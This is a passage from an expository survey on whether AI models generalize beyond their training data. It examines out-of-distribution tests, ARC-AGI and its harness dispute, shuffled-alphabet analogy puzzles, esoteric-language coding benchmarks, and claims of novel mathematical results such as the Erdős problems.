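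The 17.8% accuracy was still far better than guessing among hundreds of labels. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore help models recognize renditions, but much less efficiently than renditions do.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures that the web does not contain. The older test ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs, and pictures like these are easy to find in LAION. Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another turns it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The others shift strips of the image and its colours, overlay geometric shapes, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

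The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are out-of-distribution is indirect. Models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a distortion can be hard even if it is common in the training data. Li and colleagues also compared average image features extracted with a CLIP network, and found a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This shows that LAION-C's images are less typical of LAION than ImageNet-C's, but LAION could still contain similar ones. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, so LAION almost certainly contains some of each.

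Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people sort the distorted pictures into 16 categories in a laboratory. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the brightness checkerboard. They were about equal on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and picking the best of 58 models gives more chances of a high score than picking the best of 19 people. Models and people also made different mistakes, and the team suspects that models use cues such as background pixels.

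Training on the distortions still helped, even where the best models already match people. One large model averaged about 57% across the six types, and about 88% after further training on pictures with the same distortions.

The two studies are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style from the training data of fairly small models, whereas the models that did well on LAION-C had trained on large collections with many kinds of altered pictures. Those pictures may have taught them to ignore clutter in general. Similarly, as the previous section described, models handled combinations of properties better when they had seen more related combinations.

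### Common tasks and rare tasks

Some researchers predict a gradual decline instead of a boundary, with models succeeding less often as a task or its answer becomes rarer in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022), an early example, found that models trained on the Pile did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in that corpus than with rare ones. Multiplying by 24 is no harder in principle than multiplying by 23, so a model using a general method of multiplication should not show this effect.

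*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) extended the idea to whole tasks. Like the RAVEN study, it was led by Thomas McCoy. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sequence of words, but 13% when it was improbable. It also did much better with a shift of 13 letters, which is common on internet forums, than with rarely used shifts that call for the same procedure. In 2024, McCoy and his colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its largest improvements over earlier models were on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the answer was probable.

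The slope also appears in later work on images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* found that CLIP recognizes an object less accurately when the training captions rarely mention it together with its surroundings. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the least common combinations than for the most common. Lin and colleagues reported in 2026 that ten recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, did notably worse on unusual instances of common categories, so a category's frequency alone does not predict success.

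This view has held up better as a description of relative difficulty than as a limit on what models can do. Rare cases remain harder than common ones, but o1's gains on rare tasks and the LAION-C results show that models can succeed on them. The view also needs a rule for deciding which examples count as the same task. Decoding a shift of 12 is rare, but decoding ciphers in general is common, and which frequency matters depends on what the model has learned to treat alike.

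### Unfamiliar to the model itself

That difficulty suggests defining the boundary by what the model has learned instead of what the corpus contains. Lin and colleagues call an object out-of-distribution if a model has not learned to connect it reliably with its name, which includes objects that are marginal to a scene or in an unusual form. They measure how strongly a caption *c* and an image *x* go together by their pointwise mutual information, log [*p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*))], which is high when the two occur together much more often than chance would produce. They approximate this with scores from CLIP-like models. Items that score low on several models form the hard part of the test, and items on which the models disagree form the easy part.

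The definition is workable for closed models, but it can confuse difficulty with novelty. For example, many web photographs show cups at the edge of a table, yet a small cup in the background may count as out-of-distribution. If the models used to select the test items share weaknesses with the models being tested, low scores are partly a result of the selection.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look inside the language model. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They reason that an unfamiliar input should need more features, or rarer ones, or should resist accurate reconstruction. Their energy score adds these signs together for each token:

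> *F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ · log((1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the model's activity at the token, *Dz* is the reconstruction, and *s* is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data. Feature *i* has strength *z*ᵢ and is active on a share *p*ᵢ of the training examples. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 2 adds about 9.2 to the score if it is active on 1% of examples and nothing if it is active on half of them.

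The team first built a case in which they knew where the training distribution ended. They trained a small model, letter by letter, on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then added typos to new stories. With a typo in every word, the model's activity involved nearly 30% more features than with clean text. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in only a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the score can indicate how unfamiliar a text is but doesn't mark a sharp boundary.

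The researchers also compared the energy score with two established measures, the model's uncertainty about the next token and the distance of its internal activity from the average for its training data. On the same stories with typos, the energy score had almost no correlation with either (below 0.09 in absolute value). All those stories had typos in a fifth of their words, and measures that separate clean text from damaged text can still rank the damaged stories differently. The energy score was the most useful of the three for picking examples for further training. Models trained on the stories it ranked as most unfamiliar learned to handle typos better than models trained on the most familiar ones.

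To test larger models, the team added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had noticed the typos. The number of active features in Llama rose along with the errors. But its autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, so a high score may partly mean that an input is unfamiliar to the autoencoder, even if Llama was trained on many similar inputs.

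Llama's web training data must contain many typos, so misspelled text in general is within its training distribution. Contamination may explain part of the drop, because if Llama had seen some MMLU questions in training, a typo would keep them from matching the wording it had memorized. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models have already seen, and the drop was similar but somewhat smaller.

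## Can a task be made that no web-trained model has met?

A test builder can write a task that was probably never on the web and see whether a model solves it, without having to determine where the training distribution ends. Builders mainly rely on four methods.

| Device | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Copies of the test items in the training data, unless someone leaks them | Training on many similar items |
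| Material dated after the training cutoff | Copies made before that date | Older items of the same kind, and later updates to the model |
| Altered rules | Answers that are right only under the usual rules | Whether the altered task is new or just harder |
| Invented environments | Advance knowledge of that particular environment | Resemblance to existing games and puzzles |

These devices work well under a strict matching rule, which treats two tasks as the same only if one copies the other. Under a looser rule they guarantee much less, because a task that nobody has written before may still be of a kind that is common on the web.

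### New to the system, new to its developers

In the best-known account of this problem, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, a system's ability to handle situations it has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

Evans's ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Any given puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had studied such puzzles and written a method for solving them into the code. Chollet concludes that in such cases the developer solves the test.

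Evans knew more about the puzzles than he built into his program. Developers of language models can also know less about a task than the training data contains, because nobody at an AI company has read the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus. A task can therefore be new to them but already in the corpus because somebody once posted it on a forum. It can also be absent from the web but familiar to the developers, who can train the model on thousands of tasks like it. To be new in the developer-aware sense, a task must be both absent from the training data and unfamiliar to the developers.

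Chollet also ranks generalization by scope. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible position does not generalize at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalization covers new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs for a program trained to tell cats from dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee. A car would need it to drive itself anywhere. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet thought only humans and possibly some other animals had it.

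Chollet argues that testing the broader kinds of generalization requires many tasks that are unknown to both the system and its developers. Publishing a large collection of tasks is not enough, because developers can prepare for each one. Skill at a known task is also weak evidence of intelligence, since enough training data can produce almost any level of skill. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

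### Private and recent test items

A private test set loses its value if its questions leak. Testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could in principle keep them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the best-known test based on Chollet's ideas, therefore has a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private one that it shares with very few partners. Secrecy also makes results harder to check. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar games, used only the foundation's 25 public games because the other 110 are not available for general academic use.

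Questions written after a model's training cutoff protect against copying even if they are public, at least until the next model trains on them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that earlier work found some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the widely used mathematics test GSM8k. The difference suggests that GSM8k was contaminated, but GSM1k scores mostly measure local generalization, because the new problems are of the same kind.

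Sharma and Chopra's own benchmark, a test of programming in obscure languages, has the same limitation. They expect its protection against contamination to weaken as models grow, so they plan to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. The new problems will come from "the same algorithmic distribution" as the 80 public ones. No model will have seen the new problems, but a model that has learned to solve the public ones will have practised on similar problems.

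### ARC-AGI, versions 1 and 2

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing one helps little with the next.

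The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%, and the breakthrough technique was to train models further during the test. The foundation says that models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly in March 2026. It credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with the first strong results by general-purpose models.

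The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the same format but using puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, which is too low to distinguish from noise. The best system from the 2024 competition fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. The new puzzles were also harder for people, who needed about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 in the first version, so the drops alone don't show that the systems had learned the first test and not the underlying ability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, adds that a system can reach the same score by exploiting regularities in the benchmark or by combining reusable parts to solve new puzzles.

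Developers can also have a model write similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program has checked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the test. The private items would still be unseen, but solving them would require little adaptation. NVIDIA's NVARC team, which won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, used a relatively small model with generated data and further training at test time.

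The foundation believes that something similar has happened with the leading commercial models, whether or not their developers intended it. It cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores its grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours.

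The colour names are good evidence that Gemini knew ARC's format, and they show that presenting a puzzle as bare numbers did not make it unfamiliar. They are weak evidence for the larger claim, because the public puzzles have been available for years and people have written about them at length, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. They do not show that Google trained Gemini on generated puzzles or that any private puzzle leaked.

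### ARC-AGI-3

For the third version, the foundation set up a small game studio. Each environment is a turn-based game on a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The private games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, so training on imitations of the public set should help less. ARC Prize has since reported that one of its 2026 competition entrants found that scores on the public games poorly predicted scores on the private leaderboard.

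The designers also treat two games as too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solution programs combined. This is a rare explicit rule for matching whole tasks, but it is lenient. If two games each need a 100-line program and share 80 of those lines, a joint program needs 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct. Extending the test to every existing video game would require a solution program for each one.

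Scores depend on how many actions a player takes, because ARC Prize follows Chollet in defining intelligence as efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a*, then

> level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above human level. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first carries a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, with four times as many actions as people, would score (1/4)² × 1/15, or about 0.4%.

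Of the models available at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the environments, but this means that at least two of ten testers completed each one, so a typical person may not complete them all.

The dispute that followed was about the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between a model and the game. The foundation wanted to exclude harnesses that contain human advice about ARC, because scores from them would measure the developers' insight. Its own trials supported this. With a harness built by researchers who had studied a few of the public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

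OpenAI objected that the official harness held its models back for a different reason. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The settings help with any long task and contain no hints about the games, so they differ from the advice the foundation wanted to keep out. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago.

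The size of this effect became clear in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it described the games in compact logical rules and its own shorthand. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, as TNW's own launch coverage had done.

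Even the lower of Astra's scores is more than a hundred times the best score at launch. Astra is unlikely to have scored this well by memorizing the test games, since they were not public, although the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks whenever it tests a model through a company's servers. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because the public set had been available for about five months and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data. The differences between the public and private games make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

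### Does the goalpost move?

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as models improved, which invites the old charge that people change the standard once a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck used the term "AI effect" for critics' habit of saying that something was not really thinking whenever a computer learned to do it, such as playing good checkers.

Chollet argued in 2019 that no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless it is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a chess program because its skill may come entirely from its programmers.

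This answer works well for chess but less well for ARC, which Chollet built to test that kind of learning. To discount a high ARC score, he must also claim that developers have covered the range of possible puzzles with practice examples, so that solving one no longer requires learning anything. The foundation makes this claim about versions 1 and 2, but the evidence described above shows more clearly that this could have happened than that it did. The foundation still accepts that the reasoning models have some ability to adapt to new problems, and it says that ARC scores correctly signalled a real advance.

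The foundation also calls the gap it wants to measure, between current AI and human-level ability, "definitionally a moving target". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Models will score low at launch on a test chosen this way, whatever they can do elsewhere. The 0.50% therefore shows that the builders had found tasks on which models were far behind people, but not how common such tasks are.

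For the third version, the foundation published its standard before any model came close to meeting it. A system beats the test when it matches or exceeds human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, averaged over all the private games. Astra's run with the adapter meets this standard on the semi-private set, which contains half of the private games. The foundation still describes the games as new. In a statement published by OpenAI, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra's ability to solve "novel environments" a step change.

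### Shuffling the alphabet

Inventing games takes a studio, so changing the rules of a familiar task is much cheaper. A dispute about letter-string puzzles shows what can go wrong. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb and colleagues wrote new puzzles of this kind and gave them to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall.

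Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might have relied on material from its training data. The puzzles were new, but they used the alphabet, one of the most familiar sequences. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet and increased the distance between letters, reasoning that a general ability to draw analogies should not depend on which alphabet a puzzle uses.

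Suppose the new alphabet begins "g t b r m k w". If the last letter moves one step along it, "g t b r" becomes "g t b m", so "t b r m" becomes "t b r k". If the last letter moves two steps, "g t b r" becomes "g t b k", so "t b r m" becomes "t b r w". There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a randomly shuffled alphabet almost certainly doesn't appear on the web. But the web has a great many examples of moving along a list.

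GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on puzzles with both changes. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran similar tests on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They also used alphabets made of symbols and added separate questions to check whether the models understood the invented alphabets.

Webb and colleagues accepted that the models scored lower on the altered puzzles but disputed the critics' explanation. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argue that these puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it performed at about the human level and explained its answers accurately. Without code, it did about as badly as the critics had reported. Since the puzzles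 were deliberately unlike anything in the training data, the team concluded that memorized answers could not explain GPT-4's success.

Both sides therefore agreed that the altered puzzles were new to the models, but disagreed about whether newness or added difficulty had caused the errors. Varying newness and difficulty separately would help to settle the question.

| | Steps of one | Steps of two |
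|---|---|---|
| Usual alphabet | Familiar, little counting | Familiar, more counting |
| Shuffled alphabet | New, little counting | New, more counting |

If scores fall mainly from the top row to the bottom, unfamiliarity is more likely the cause. If they fall mainly from left to right, counting is more likely the cause. But this design can't fully separate unfamiliarity from counting, because the usual alphabet is easy partly because it is familiar. Anyone who knows it can recall that M follows L, but in a shuffled alphabet they have to find L in the list first. Lewis and Mitchell's checks of whether a model understands the new alphabet help, since a model that passes them but still gets the analogies wrong has some other problem.

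The result with code can also be read in two ways. Code may have removed an irrelevant obstacle, as a pocket calculator would for a person. Or it may have turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar programming exercise, in which case GPT-4 succeeded by avoiding the new part. People solved the puzzles without running code, so the critics could still say that GPT-4 lacked an ability people have, even if that ability was counting rather than analogy.

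All the models in this dispute date from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about what current ones can do. The strongest systems would probably cope with a shuffled alphabet, since Astra can learn the unstated rules of whole games, but that is an inference from a different test.

### Withholding a method

Withholding a method, unlike altering the rules, keeps the conditions of a problem the same but changes how the solver has to reason. *OMEGA* (2025) applies this to mathematics, using three categories based on Boden's kinds of creativity. Exploratory generalization, like Boden's exploratory creativity, stays within a known kind of reasoning. Compositional generalization combines methods that a model learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and polynomial roots. Transformative generalization requires a different way of thinking about the problem.

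One of its training problems is to count the different five-letter words one can spell with three Cs, two As and two Ts. The direct method is to count the arrangements of each possible selection of letters, which gives 130 words. To illustrate a shift in method, suppose the question is how many of those words contain at least one T. A solver could go through the cases again, but it is quicker to subtract the 10 words without a T from 130, which gives 120.

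Separating the methods this way shows what a model has learned more clearly than a large mixed collection of problems would. But a method left out of the training problems may still be familiar from pretraining, as the hedgehogs in COGS were. For example, counting the opposite case and subtracting is standard textbook material. The transformative problems are also less radical than Boden's examples, since a solver changes strategy but not the rules of mathematics.

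### Programming languages that few people use

EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark by Sharma and Chopra, aims to keep its tasks unfamiliar by using five little-used programming languages that people designed as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs can run in any direction across a grid, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 repositories list Python as a topic, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Companies also have little reason to train models on these languages, since they have almost no commercial use.

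The 80 problems range from printing "Hello World" to classic algorithms, and a solution counts only if it passes six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, for GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

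In an earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra wrote that high scores in the usual programming languages increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The later version of the paper responds to the objection that the benchmark's languages are hard by design and that most human programmers would also do badly in them. It argues that difficulty alone cannot explain scores this low, because models have solved very hard problems in mathematics. One of the two researchers also wrote correct solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter to run the code.

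That shows the problems are solvable, but it does not separate rarity from difficulty, as the researchers admit. They suggest testing models on an artificial language and controlling how much of it the models see in training. Their figures also show that rarity does not determine the scores. Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), but no model solved any Whitespace problem.

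In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on four of the languages. The agents could save files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench website listed 13.8% as the best result on Brainfuck for an agent with such tools. By June, GPT-5.4 had reached 98.8% on Brainfuck and an average of 99.7% across the four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

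The strongest agents often wrote, tested and corrected Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, rather than writing Brainfuck themselves. GPT-5.4's results at its "xhigh" reasoning setting depended heavily on the conditions.

| Conditions | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Up to five revisions with feedback from test runs | 5 |
| Agent with unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
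| The same agent, free to generate Brainfuck with another program | 79 |

GPT-5.4 did about as well when it generated the code with JavaScript or Rust. The agent did most of the work in a language it already knew well, so only the translation into Brainfuck was new. Programmers do much the same when they use a compiler instead of writing machine code. Compilers that produce Brainfuck are a common hobby project, so even this strategy may not have been new to the model.

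Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. Three of the six agents solved all 80 problems, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 81%. The earlier scores of zero therefore did not show that these models could not write programs in it. Being able to save and test files may make it easier for an agent to write a program made entirely of invisible characters, though the study did not test this.

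Weaker agents did not close the gap as easily. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the winning strategy, and its Brainfuck score stayed at 12 out of 80. When they also gave it a small library of helper code, drawn mainly from Opus's work and containing no solutions, it solved 64. In Chollet's terms, part of that improvement should be credited to whoever supplied the library. With the same library, Haiku 4.5 solved only seven.

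## New to the model or new to the world?

The people who designed the ARC-AGI games already knew how to win them, so a model that wins one has not discovered anything new to humanity. To meet Boden's standard of historical novelty, a result must be new relative to the whole human record, not just one model's training data. Since 2025, AI companies have claimed this kind of novelty for results in mathematics and biology, but several of the claims were narrowed or disputed after outsiders examined them.

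A model can't have copied a result whole if nobody has recorded it, but it may have needed only a small step to reach it. Suppose one paper proves that A implies B and another proves that B implies C. If nobody has put them together, "A implies C" is historically new, although anyone who had read both papers could quickly infer it.

Some steps of this kind are valuable. The information scientist Don Swanson gave an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others, which did not cite them, reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and pale, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help these patients was new, although he drew it entirely from published findings.

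A result that people already know can also be new to a model if it was not in the training data. A model that reaches such a result on its own has rediscovered it. Unpublished work may still be in the training data, because researchers paste drafts into chatbots and a company may train on those conversations, depending on the user's settings.

| | In the model's training data | Not in the training data |
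|---|---|---|
| Published | Possibly copied | Rediscovery |
| Recorded but unpublished | Possibly copied, yet new to almost every reader | Rediscovery, yet new to almost every reader |
| Never recorded | Impossible | New to the model and to the world |

An outsider can easily mistake the middle row for the bottom one.

### Checking priority

Scientists settle who was first by comparing dates, such as the day a journal received a manuscript or the timestamp on a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. They look for earlier work by searching databases, following citations and asking specialists. A claim to be first remains provisional even if they find nothing, because a single earlier paper would disprove it.

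The literature search is the least reliable step because the same result may appear in another field under another name, or as a minor lemma in a paper about something else. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, but this check can't show whether a theorem is new.

Claims by models carry a further risk, because a model is more likely to produce an answer when one already exists in print. Let *q* be the share of supposedly open problems that have a forgotten published solution, and suppose the model gives a correct answer to all of those. Let *r* be the share of the truly open problems that it solves, and *s* the chance that a search finds an earlier solution when there is one. Among the answers that survive the search,

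> share that are new = (1 − *q*)*r* / ((1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(1 − *s*))

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 10% and *r* is 2%. Without any search, only 15% of the model's answers would be new. A search that finds four in five of the earlier solutions would raise that share to 47%, so a team that ran it would still be wrong in about half its claims of novelty. If the model could solve 20% of the truly open problems, 90% of the answers that survived the same search would be new. Claims of novelty therefore deserve more trust as models get better at solving open problems, even if the searches don't improve.

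### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" one of them by realizing that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI mathematician, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

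Bloom called the claimed GPT-5 breakthrough "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post about it.

Some critics then misdescribed the episode in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the false claim of novelty came from a person who misread a list. According to Scientific American, the search began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed a problem into ChatGPT and it pointed him to a reference. Bubeck's post also credited the earlier solution.

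The mathematician Terence Tao considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, and results over the following months supported his view. By the time of Scientific American's article, AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly through better searching. In many other cases, the article reports, models combined existing theorems. Those solutions resemble Swanson's, since the result may be new even though its parts were already published.

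The evidence for novelty was much stronger in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős proposed that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*, and the disproof shows that it can grow faster than he thought. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that OpenAI published supporting remarks by Noga Alon, by Melanie Wood and by Bloom, who had corrected the company seven months earlier. A forgotten solution is also unlikely for a problem this famous.

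A result may be close to earlier work even if no one finds an earlier solution. In *FrontierMath*, which announced a set of unsolved research problems, Epoch AI asked whether the problems behind the early Erdős results mattered and how hard people had tried to solve them. For its own set, it collected problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* concerns a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and could not settle, then or in several later attempts. Brian plans to write up the AI's solution for publication. A specialist who has tried a problem for years is well placed to know of an earlier solution, and his failures show that how to solve it was not obvious, at least to him.

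### Sixty-eight problems that are still open

Individual successes do not show how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, gives every model the same problems and budget. Bloom's site then listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to the announcement. Bloom chose 68 that seemed the hardest and most interesting. For each one, a solution by a person had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

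*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, without help and for at most $300 each. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

The word "open" is more reliable here than it was in October 2025, because mathematicians had spent almost a year using AI to search the literature for lost solutions. Specialists are also more likely to know about a solution to a prominent problem than to an obscure one. But the test is harder than the Erdős list as a whole, because other people's AI systems had already removed many of the problems they could solve. So the 3% does not measure how often Astra would solve an open problem picked at random.

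*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures proposed by human mathematicians. Random sampling avoids choosing problems by their difficulty. However, many conjectures in papers have had little attention, and solving a neglected one is weaker evidence of originality than solving one that has defeated experts.

### Proofs that only their authors had seen

Another way to avoid the priority problem is to use results that nobody has published. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They already had the answers and put them online in encrypted form, so models couldn't read them. A model that proves one of these statements has not made a historically new discovery, because the mathematicians proved it first. But it can't have copied the proof from the web, and the mathematicians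 can check its answer against their own.

The guarantee covers only the proof, and the method may be standard in the field. It also depends on how well the contributors know the literature, because someone else may have proved an equivalent statement in different terms. *First Proof* tests only what its organizers call the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place. In Boden's terms this is mostly exploration, although a proof can require a new idea.

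OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the contributors solved them. The organizers set no rules for the first batch and did not grade it.

The second batch of First Proof problems was a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around publicly available models. One attempt failed technically and produced no answer, and at least two specialists reviewed each of the other 39. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that for seven of the ten problems at least one system's proof was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions. That count combines the four systems' results, so it is not a 70% score for any of them. The survey discloses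 that nine of its authors helped to develop or lead one of the four systems. A third batch, dated 14 October 2026, tests five systems on ten more problems with unpublished solutions of at most 12 pages.

These results show that models can often prove research-level statements whose proofs are not on the web. Together with the unit-distance result, they make it hard to argue that a model can only return what someone has already written. It is less clear from them how much of each proof consists of standard steps. To find out, specialists would have to compare each proof with the closest published arguments.

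### Anthropic's enzyme

A biological finding may be partly old and partly new, whereas mathematicians can at least agree on what a theorem states. That affected a claim Anthropic made on 23 September 2026. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

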